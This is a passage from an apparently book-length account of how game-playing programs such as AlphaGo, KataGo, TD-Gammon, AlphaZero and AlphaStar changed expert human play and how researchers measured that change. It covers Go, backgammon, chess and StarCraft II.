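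*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 749,190 moves. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The two-point figure is not directly comparable with the 0.60 points in the other study, because the researchers judged the moves with different programs.

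Some other change in professional Go at about the same time could still explain the improvement. The best evidence against this comes from South Korean players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the army. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci report that these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service could have held the players back in other ways, but the comparison makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend.

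### Memory or judgement

Players could have improved by memorizing the programs' moves, by learning to judge positions better, or both. Several findings suggest memorization. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement between players' moves and the program's suggestions. In the 2020 study, players improved mainly in the first 50 moves, with no obvious gain from move 51 to move 140, where better judgement should also have helped.

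The rise in novelty looks like evidence for the other side, and Shin and colleagues suggest that programs may have encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. But their measure counts a new move the same whether the player thought of it at the board or found it at home with an engine and memorized it.

On the other hand, players can rarely use a memorized 50-move opening, because nearly all games differ from every earlier recorded game by move 21. They can still play a memorized joseki in one corner when the rest of the board is unfamiliar, but they have to decide whether it suits the stones elsewhere. The gains between moves 21 and 50 therefore probably required some judgement as well as memory, though these figures cannot separate the two.

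David Wu, KataGo's main developer, accepts that openings have changed a lot but doubts that the new ones matter much to human players. By the standards of today's programs, many of Master's 60 opponents were already in serious trouble when the opening ended, and he thinks this would happen less now. But a small advantage that decides a game between top programs can easily disappear among the larger mistakes that humans make later. Wu guesses that players benefit more from quick, consistent feedback on their mistakes, as chess players have long done. He is a strong amateur, not a professional, but he has spent a lot of time studying games with KataGo.

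Recent figures on errors support the first part of his argument. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often professionals since 2016 lost at least three points with a single move while the game was still close. They made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, about 5 to 10% of moves were errors of this size, and by moves 170 to 190 the rate was approaching 15%. One of these mistakes can easily lose more than a better joseki gains. The 15 points in the earlier calculation therefore probably overstate what the improved openings are worth to people, because KataGo's winning chances are based on far more accurate play afterwards.

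The second part of Wu's argument is harder to test. The timing is consistent with it, since players improved when they got programs they could use to check their own games. But if feedback were the main cause, the middle game would probably have improved too, and the 2020 study found no such gain. That study covered only the first few years, so a slower improvement could have come later.

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change that extended beyond the opening. They measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. For a given position, they used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. They repeated this to calculate how strongly each pair was linked. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths,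 which grows when many parts of the board are connected at once. For example, it equals *w* for two groups joined by a link of strength *w*, and 2*w* for three groups that are all linked to one another at that strength.

Tension in professional games was roughly flat from 1980 until about 2008, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and stayed above its old level through 2026. Modern professionals leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, and in this respect their games look more like those of strong programs. General improvement does not easily explain the rise, because higher-ranked players have lower tension than lower-ranked ones.

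The paper's title attributes the change to AI, which is a stronger claim than these dates support. The rise began eight years before the Seoul match, when the best programs were still much weaker than professionals. AlphaGo may have accelerated an existing trend. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that links AI to professionals converging on fewer patterns of play.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

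In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a Seoul match marking ten years since AlphaGo's victory over Lee. Shin had a two-stone handicap, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily put this head start at roughly 18 points. Lee had played AlphaGo without a handicap, so the two results are not comparable, but a reader could easily miss this in a headline such as International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

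The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours plus 30 seconds a move in overtime, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. Even so, he had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones in practice. In the first game, he struggled early on against an unfamiliar approach move, then lost the rest of his lead through a miscalculation in the lower right. He resigned after 245 moves.

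Two days later, Shin tried to give KataGo fewer chances to catch up. When it invaded at the 3-3 point in the lower right, he passed over a simple continuation for a much longer one, which professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". The players made the first 53 moves in about five minutes, and by then the sequence had settled roughly a quarter of the board. That left KataGo fewer chances to create complications. A mistake anywhere in the sequence could have badly damaged Shin's position, but he knew it well enough to avoid one.

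Shin used memorization very effectively, but it did not win the game by itself. He had planned to avoid fighting. But at move 102, after checking that he had enough time left, he cut KataGo's large central group in two, even though the fight made the result less certain. He won by 4.5 points. He won the third game more comfortably, by 11.5 points, with a territorial style. He did not rely on the strategy that exploits KataGo's known weakness, which a later section describes.

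Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, saw the result as evidence of what people had learned by training with AI. He told The Korea Times that without the past ten years of learning, "even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult". His claim is plausible given the measured improvement in professional play, but no professional of 2016 ever played the current KataGo. Shin had also spent months studying this one opponent.

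Shin was more cautious. He thought the match showed "even in a small way" that humans could still hold their own, but he did not rank it with Lee's single win on even terms. He also thought he had noticed a weakness in KataGo, which took no desperate risks even when it was behind. He would not claim that he could beat it consistently with two stones, or say whether a rematch should use a different handicap.

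## Backgammon and chess: TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

In the early 1990s, long before Go professionals did the same, backgammon players changed their openings after studying a self-taught program, TD-Gammon, built by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. They could also check the program's advice directly, although their method had a flaw that took years to correct.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players each have 15 checkers and roll dice to move them in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Two checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. A lone checker is a *blot*, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins, and wins double if the opponent has not taken any off.

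*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned a value function by self-play. After each roll, the network scored the position that each legal move would produce, and the program played the move with the highest score. The network received a reward only at the end of the game, based on who had won and whether the win counted double.

Tesauro used much the same update rule as in the noughts-and-crosses example, where each estimate shifts a little towards the next one. He also applied each correction to earlier positions, multiplying it by a constant λ for each move back. If λ were 0.7, a correction would count 70% as much for the position one move earlier and 49% as much for the one before that.

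The untrained network played at random, and its games could last thousands of moves, while games between people last 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit its opponent's lone checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. One network that received only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned by imitating expert games. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon by giving the network Neurogammon's hand-made features, which described aspects of the board that experts considered important. TD-Gammon therefore used expert knowledge to represent positions, but it never learned by imitating expert moves.

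TD-Gammon always played its top-rated move and never deliberately explored alternatives. The dice made up for this by leading it into positions it would not have chosen. Pollack and Blair argue that such features of backgammon, along with self-play, contributed more to its success than Tesauro's learning rule did. The program became almost as strong as the best humans. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

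### Slotting or splitting

Players number the points so that their own checkers travel from 24 down to 1. Suppose the first roll of the game is a 4 and a 1. Experts used the 4 to move a checker from point 13 to point 9, then chose between two ways to play the 1. *Slotting* moves a checker from point 6 to point 5, an excellent place to block the opponent, and a second checker can secure the point next turn. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the lone checker, which sends it back 20 steps. *Splitting* moves one of the two rearmost checkers from 24 to 23, which gains less but risks little.

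According to Tesauro, nearly all experts had slotted for 30 years with rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting.

Players can test such a disagreement with a *rollout*. A computer starts from the position after each candidate play and finishes the game thousands of times, moving for both sides, with different dice each time. The play with the better average result is presumed to be the better one. In 1992, Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, and they also supported the split. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and others copied them. By 1995, Tesauro wrote, the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments.

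TD-Gammon had both proposed the play and judged it, which could bias the result. Woolsey (1995) explained how in *Opening Rolls*, an online post from the same month as Tesauro's article. A player whose slotted blots get hit may end up in a *back game*, holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late chance to hit. A program that plays back games badly will lose too many of them in its rollouts and so underrate the slot. Woolsey, one of the best players in the world, greatly admired TD-Gammon's judgement, but he considered the two plays about equal for a 2-1. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that some top players kept slotting for the same reason.

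They were partly right. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* gives results from GNU Backgammon, a later program, which played out each candidate move 46,656 times. The figures are average points won per game, without the option to double the stakes during play.

| Opening roll | Slot | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 |

Robertie writes that as programs got better at back games, the slot rose in value for all three rolls but overtook the split only for the 2-1. He attributes the difference to where the other checker lands. After a 4-1 it is on point 9, and 30 of the 36 possible rolls on the next turn make a good blocking point anyway, so there is little reason to take a risk. After a 2-1 it is on point 11, where it helps much less.

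TD-Gammon's advice on the 4-1 has therefore held up, but following it gains less than one point per hundred games. Robertie calls the margin substantial for the 4-1 and slight for the 5-1. These rollouts give the same margin for both, though the margins might differ if doubles were allowed.

The split was not new either. Robertie writes that for at least 150 years before the 1970s, players had normally split with a 2-1 because slotting was obviously risky. Slotting took over when a new generation, many of them chess players, began to win with a more ambitious style built around blocking. TD-Gammon surprised these experts by reviving a play their predecessors had preferred, now supported by thousands of simulated games.

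TD-Gammon's choices also differed from experts' on plays worth much more. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have used half the roll differently, moving his two rear checkers from point 21 to point 17. Players had traditionally considered point 17 a worse defensive position. In the program's rollout, its play scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's, more than ten times the difference between slotting and splitting with a 4-1. According to Tesauro, most experts accepted this result, though the rollout was done by the same program that had suggested the play.

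### AlphaZero's attacking chess

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned through self-play without any human games, but it played chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Its main opponent in chess was Stockfish, an engine that evaluated positions using rules written by its programmers.

The fullest account of AlphaZero's style is a 2019 book by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* reports that they studied more than 2,000 unpublished games for the book. In DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, Sadler says that players will first notice "the way its pieces swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". The program readily gave up pawns and pieces without winning them back soon. It also often advanced a *rook's pawn*, one of the two that start at the edges of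 the board, towards the enemy king.

The Spectator's *Game changer* (2019) features a 2017 game against Stockfish that shows both habits. AlphaZero, playing White, offered a pawn in the opening, and Stockfish's knight took it on move 8. AlphaZero did not try to win it back. It brought its queen to g4 by move 15 and drove a black knight to the edge of the board, but had no immediate way to win.

The rook's pawn began advancing much later, reaching h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42, where it controlled g7, a square beside Black's king. Stockfish then captured another pawn with its queen on e5. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and on move 45 the queen retreated to the corner, h8. Black's own king and pawn blocked it there, so its only way out was the diagonal through g7.

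AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight on move 47 and closed the diagonal with its other rook two moves later. Stockfish was then four points ahead by the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1). But its queen could do almost nothing, and Stockfish soon ran short of useful moves. It gave up the queen for a rook on move 56, and AlphaZero won four moves later.

A pawn sacrifice on move 8 is hard to justify by calculating 40 moves ahead, so AlphaZero's value function had to rate active pieces as worth the pawn long before the outcome was clear. Sadler and Regan's readers could see the idea by playing through the moves, but the game does not prove that every such sacrifice was sound.

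Much of this style had precedents. DeepMind says AlphaZero rediscovered common human openings and familiar ideas about king safety and pawn structure. The Spectator compares its aggressive, sacrificial play to Kasparov's, and players had used rook's pawns to open lines against a king long before 2017. AlphaZero's patience was less familiar. The Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *Game Changer pawn sacrifices and knight manoeuvres* describes AlphaZero bringing unlikely pieces into the attack in ways that people would think gave up too much or took too long. That suggests strong players knew such ideas but tended to reject them, as poker professionals had rejected overbets.

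A playing style is also harder to copy than a reply to an opening roll. In ChessBase India's *Game Changer*, Regan recommended the rook-pawn advances and other attacking ideas to club players. New in Chess, the book's publisher, says the book's launch at the Wijk aan Zee tournament in January 2019 let the world's best players start applying the new knowledge. A publisher's account of its own book is weak evidence that players adopted the ideas, though they had good reason to be interested.

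### How chess knowledge arose during training

AlphaZero sacrifices pieces so freely that it might seem to value them differently from people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined its network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They saved copies of the network at intervals over a million training steps and recorded the internal numbers each copy computed for a large set of positions. They then used a weighted sum of these numbers to try to predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player could capture the enemy queen. If the prediction succeeds on new positions, the network contains information closely related to the concept, though it may not use that information to choose moves.

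Many concepts were hard to predict until about training step 32,000, then quickly became easier. McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's value function from human concepts. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, mattered first. King safety and mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move, became important later. When the researchers used only the number of pieces of each type, the weights settled near the traditional piece values after about 128,000 steps. This suggests that AlphaZero valued pieces much as people do on average, and that its sacrifices are better explained by the other factors in its evaluation.

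Kramnik reached similar conclusions before seeing the other results, by studying samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He thought the version from step 16,000 lost to the one from step 32,000 because it misjudged material. The next version, from step 64,000, judged king safety better and made long-term sacrifices that its predecessor underestimated. The version from step 128,000 had learned which attacks would fail, so it could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. AlphaZero's attacking style therefore seems to have developed together with its defence.

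AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves with entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally likely moves. In recorded games from before 1800, that number was only 1.3, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the 20th century it had grown to about 3.7. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of seven or eight. Some of the remaining variety came from noise that DeepMind added to the training games to encourage exploration, so AlphaZero didn't necessarily consider seven or eight first moves equally good.

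The researchers also compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. They looked at the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black usually replies by pushing a rook's pawn to challenge the bishop (3...a6) or bringing out the other knight (the Berlin Defence). After a million steps, the four networks gave these replies the following prior probabilities.

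| Training run | Berlin Defence | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. Someone who had seen only the second run might conclude that AlphaZero had independently confirmed his choice, while someone who had seen only the first might conclude that the traditional view was right. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the replies, so both kinds of network may have settled on a good move. The chess concepts, however, developed in much the same way when they repeated that analysis on a second run.

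### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues searched the network for concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

They defined a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and represented it by a vector, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers. To find one, they started with a position in which AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another. They then looked for a vector with as few non-zero weights as possible that gave positions in the higher-rated line higher scores than positions in the lower-rated line.

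Suppose the network had only three internal numbers, with the values 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred moves and 3, 1 and 1 after the rejected ones. A vector with the weights 0, 1 and 0 would score the two positions 5 and 1. It picks out the only number that is higher after the preferred moves, which might represent something AlphaZero was trying to achieve. The real calculation compared many more numbers at several points along each line, and it also allowed for plans to avoid something.

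A vector found this way could easily be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was for teachability. They collected positions that strongly illustrated a concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play such positions well. They discarded the concept if the training did not help this version find the right moves in other positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

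The second filter was for novelty. The researchers compared how AlphaZero's network represented positions from its own games and positions from grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector better than the patterns in grandmaster games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would have survived both filters.

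An idea can pass the novelty filter without being new to experts. A grandmaster may understand it well but rarely get the chance to play it, or may reject it as too slow, so it could be almost absent from the game records.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

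They therefore taught the concepts through examples. The four grandmasters, who included current and former world champions, first chose moves in unfamiliar positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The scores are the percentage of positions in which the grandmasters found AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
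|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that people find such plans difficult out of habit, because experienced players have learned which ideas usually belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero combined familiar ideas more freely.

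The scores are encouraging but rest on few positions. They correspond to 12 positions before teaching and 12 after for three of the players, and 16 each time for the fourth, who improved by only one correct answer. No comparison group of grandmasters tried both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from practice or an easier second set. The journal version says the results "suggest an improvement", but its abstract still presents the experiment as showing that such teaching is possible at the highest level.

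Players who can find AlphaZero's move in a selected position also may not win more games, because in a real game nobody tells them that the position calls for an unusual plan.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have absorbed the particular concepts, or become more willing to consider quiet or strange-looking moves after seeing AlphaZero play several. Testing them on concepts they had not studied would help separate these explanations. If they improved just as much on those, the examples had probably changed how they approached positions in general.

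## AlphaStar in StarCraft II

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Both players met strategies they had not expected, but AlphaStar could also control its units in ways that people probably cannot. This makes the program difficult to judge, because the success of a StarCraft II strategy also depends on how quickly and precisely the player controls an army. For the same reason, a StarCraft II strategy is harder to copy than one of AlphaZero's chess moves.

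### The game and the matches

StarCraft II players fight in real time, without taking turns. Each begins with a base and a few workers, which gather resources. Players spend these on more workers, fighting units, better technology and further bases. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to learn what the other side is planning. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and professionals usually specialize in one.

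DeepMind trained its agents only for games between two Protoss players on a single map, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the results. Their first opponent was Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a Zerg specialist who was good enough with Protoss to play in Grandmaster, the top league on the public servers. The second was Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates the two matches to 12 and 19 December. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

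DeepMind picked a different agent for each game from hundreds that had trained against one another, so a professional who had worked out one agent's habits faced new ones in the next game. According to PCGamesN, MaNa told the broadcast's interviewers that AlphaStar's strategies were hard to predict and counter because high-level players seldom use ones like them.

### Where AlphaStar departed from accepted play

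AlphaStar built more workers than professionals do. A base normally has eight mineral patches, and two workers can mine a patch at close to full speed. A third spends much of its time waiting, so players usually stop at around 16 workers and save for a second base. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, noted that AlphaStar kept building workers even when this delayed its second base. He thought the extra workers might be useful as replacements for any lost in raids, a common way to damage an opponent's economy.

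Suppose one player has 16 workers and the other 21, and each loses five in a raid. The first player's mining falls by almost a third, while the second still has 16 workers and loses very little income. But the five extra workers cost 250 minerals, more than half the 400 needed for a new base, which is a lot to spend if no raid comes. In GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, suggested that building the extra workers might challenge the accepted wisdom among top players.

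AlphaStar also relied heavily on Stalkers, especially against MaNa. Stalkers are mobile units, available early, that can shoot ground and air targets. An upgrade called Blink lets them jump a short distance instantly. Every Protoss player builds some, but the standard counter to a large number of them is the Immortal, a slower and tougher unit that does extra damage to armoured targets such as Stalkers. Players are expected to switch to other units when they see their opponent building Immortals.

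In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar stuck with Stalkers and destroyed all of his Immortals. It controlled three groups at once, attacking with each and then pulling it back. A Stalker that jumps away just before it dies can recover and shoot again, so an army controlled this well loses far fewer units than usual. Irpan wrote that AlphaStar sometimes seemed to build Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense". He suspected the strategy might only work with superhuman control.

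One of the agents that beat TLO built many Disruptors. A Disruptor releases a ball of energy that explodes after a short delay and can wipe out a cluster of enemies, but the explosion also harms its owner's units. Players therefore tend to use a few to support a conventional army. PCGamesN listed the massed Disruptors among the nonstandard choices for games between two Protoss players.

The agent may have built so many Disruptors because it could aim and time each shot well, although it sometimes hit its own army. It may also have been trained to build them. To keep its agents varied, DeepMind gave some of them an extra incentive to build more of a particular unit, but it does not say whether this agent was one of them. If it was, its designers had partly encouraged the strategy, even if they had not predicted how well it would work.

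AlphaStar also kept attacking up ramps. A player's first base usually stands on high ground with one narrow way up. Attackers arrive a few at a time and cannot see the defenders above them until one of their units reaches the top, so professionals avoid storming a defended ramp unless they are well ahead. AlphaStar's precise control probably reduced its losses in such attacks, because it could pull units back before many died.

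AlphaStar's training opponents may also have encouraged its habit of storming ramps. PCGamesN reported that the agents that played TLO failed to wall off their bases early in the game. Ramps are easier to storm in training against opponents without walls than in a match against a careful professional.

TLO said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", and that it had shown him strategies he had not thought of. MaNa described a "different kind of StarCraft" that he had not experienced before, but he also said that AlphaStar had a "very human style", which he had not expected. These comments are compatible if the agents combined human-looking moves in unfamiliar proportions. After a limited search, Irpan concluded that none of the strategies was entirely new and that AlphaStar had taken known ideas further than people had.

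### Speed or strategy

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its reaction time averaged about 350 milliseconds. David Silver, who co-led the project, told GamesBeat that these figures were a sign of smarter play rather than frantic clicking. In its post, DeepMind also attributed the wins to better decisions about the economy and in battle, rather than to click rate, reaction time or AlphaStar's view of the map.

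Average action rates are a poor test of whether AlphaStar had a speed advantage. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to its post, explaining that TLO's average was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, which register many actions that achieve little. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

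DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, but the limits still allowed such bursts. Irpan reports that they were 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and AlphaStar could in principle take them all in one second, at a rate of 3,000 APM, and then do nothing for the other four. Viewers of the broadcast saw the APM counter reach 900 and even 1,500 during battles.

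Korzekwa, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, examined the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, while focusing fire on MaNa's most vulnerable units, lifting others off the ground to disable them, and steering its army away from dangerous positions.

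Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals, choosing most of them because someone had recommended a player as exceptionally fast. In combat, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM). After discounting repeated clicks and orders to the base, he could not confidently say that any of them exceeded 400 to 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it reached nearly 500 APM or more in its fastest five seconds of combat, with no wasted clicks. One professional won a tournament game without exceeding 215 APM in any battle that Korzekwa measured.

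Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He is not an expert player, he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. But the gap between AlphaStar and the professionals was so large that such errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

AlphaStar had other advantages besides speed. It gave orders directly to units and coordinates, so it could not misclick. It also received information about everything its units could see across the map, whereas a person has to move a camera and see one screen at a time. That made attacks on several fronts much easier to manage. When MaNa tried to sneak in Dark Templars, which are invisible except for a faint shimmer, AlphaStar began building units that could detect them the instant they came into range. According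 to Irpan, no human could have reacted so quickly. The game's data listed the Dark Templars and their positions, so AlphaStar did not have to notice the shimmer.

In response to the objection that AlphaStar could see more of the map at once than a human player, DeepMind trained another agent that had to use the in-game camera. This agent became almost as strong as the original on the company's internal rankings. But those rankings were based on games against other AlphaStar agents, so they are weak evidence of how much the wider view helped against people.

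The critics have the stronger argument about the matches with MaNa, but speed alone cannot explain AlphaStar's wins. Hand-programmed StarCraft bots had been taking thousands of actions per minute for years without beating a professional. AlphaStar also had to judge when to attack, when to retreat and which targets to choose, and Irpan found those judgements impressive in themselves. Speed and strategy are hard to separate, though, because massing Stalkers makes sense for a player who can control them as AlphaStar did. It remains doubtful whether the strategy would be any good for a human player.

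### MaNa's live win

MaNa played one more game during the January broadcast, against a prototype that had to move a camera and that DeepMind had trained for only seven days. AlphaStar took an early lead. MaNa then threatened its base with Immortals carried in a Warp Prism, a flying transport. When AlphaStar pulled its army back to defend, MaNa flew the Immortals out of reach and returned later. A few Stalkers left at home might have driven off the transport, but AlphaStar did not divide its forces sensibly. MaNa used the time to build an army made up mostly of Immortals and won.

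Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it had to give up one of its superhuman advantages, but the camera was not the only difference. The prototype had trained for about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The December agents had won 94% of DeepMind's internal games against agents with roughly the prototype's training. MaNa also had five weeks to think about his earlier defeats.

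Korzekwa also considered that all the agents might have had flaws of this kind, and that MaNa needed six games to find one. He thought the camera and the short training were more likely explanations, but could not rule this one out. A single game is not enough evidence to decide between them.

Whatever the cause, the game showed how badly an agent could cope with an unfamiliar problem. AlphaStar did not learn during a match, so it could respond well only if training had prepared it for something similar. A person who falls for the same trick twice will usually try something else the third time, but if no agent in training had used repeated raids by transport, AlphaStar had no practised response and could not work one out during the game. DeepMind therefore needed training opponents that would find such weaknesses before people did.

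### League training

Ordinary self-play tends to leave gaps of this kind because StarCraft, like rock-paper-scissors, has no single best strategy. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains what can go wrong. Suppose an agent mostly plays rock. A copy that trains against it learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock, so the agents make no overall progress even though each one beats its predecessor.

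The post illustrates the same problem with StarCraft units. Immortals beat Stalkers but, unlike Stalkers, cannot shoot at flying Void Rays. An agent that practises only against Stalkers will learn to build Immortals and may forget how to deal with Void Rays. It may also drop a good strategy too early, because some strategies take longer to learn and look weak until mastered.

League training addresses this by having agents keep playing old opponents. For the December matches, DeepMind first used imitation learning to produce a basic agent. Copies of this agent entered a league, played one another and updated their policies according to the results. At intervals, DeepMind froze some agents, which stayed in the league as unchanging opponents, and branched new competitors from existing ones. It also gave the agents different objectives. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another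 had to beat a range of opponents and build more of a certain unit.

The league trained for 14 days, during which an agent could experience up to 200 years of play. DeepMind then looked for the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any other mixture. DeepMind drew its agents for the professional matches from the league's equilibrium, which is why the players met such varied opponents.

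The favoured strategies changed over the 14 days of training. At first, agents did well with risky early attacks, such as building Photon Cannons (defensive turrets) near the enemy's base or sending in invisible Dark Templars. These attacks win quickly against an unprepared opponent but usually leave the attacker behind if they fail. They disappeared as agents learned to defend against them. Later agents built extra workers to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two Oracles (fast flying raiders) to disrupt the opponent's mining.

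These last two developments may be related, though DeepMind does not connect them. Spare workers are worth more in a league where many opponents raid the mining area. Building them, the habit that surprised professionals, could therefore have been a good response to other AlphaStar agents even if it was not the best way to play against people.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a redesigned league with three kinds of agent. *Main agents* try to beat every agent in the league, and later play humans. *Main exploiters* train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. *League exploiters* look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. Once it succeeds or runs out of time, the league stores a frozen copy, and the exploiter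 often starts again from the imitation policy and looks for another weakness.

Main agents spent about a third of their games in self-play. In most of the rest, they played frozen opponents, facing the harder ones more often. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's share of the games is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Exploiters and struggling main agents could use *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. The next table applies both rules to a hypothetical league of three opponents, with *p* = 2.

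| Agent's chance of beating the opponent | Share of games under (1 − *x*)² | Share of games under *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule matters most when a weakness is rare. For example, an agent might beat each of 99 opponents 90% of the time and always lose to one other. If it played everyone equally often, it would meet that opponent in only 1% of its games and could win 89% overall without fixing the weakness. Under the first rule, with *p* = 2, about half of its games would be against that opponent.

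Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in smaller training runs, with Protoss agents on one map. They rated each version by its results against a fixed group of test agents. A league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The cycling problem appeared when they compared pure self-play with a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. The two methods had similar ratings, 1,519 and 1,540, which did not show how much the self-play agent had forgotten. It won only 46% of its games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the other agent.

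The exploiters probably also changed how AlphaStar defended its base. The agents that played TLO in December often built no early wall. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO, who had by then joined the project, described a game in which the new AlphaStar built a wall with a deliberate gap and plugged the gap with a single unit. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning, and the exploiters in particular, because an exploiter would slip through any wall with a hole in it.

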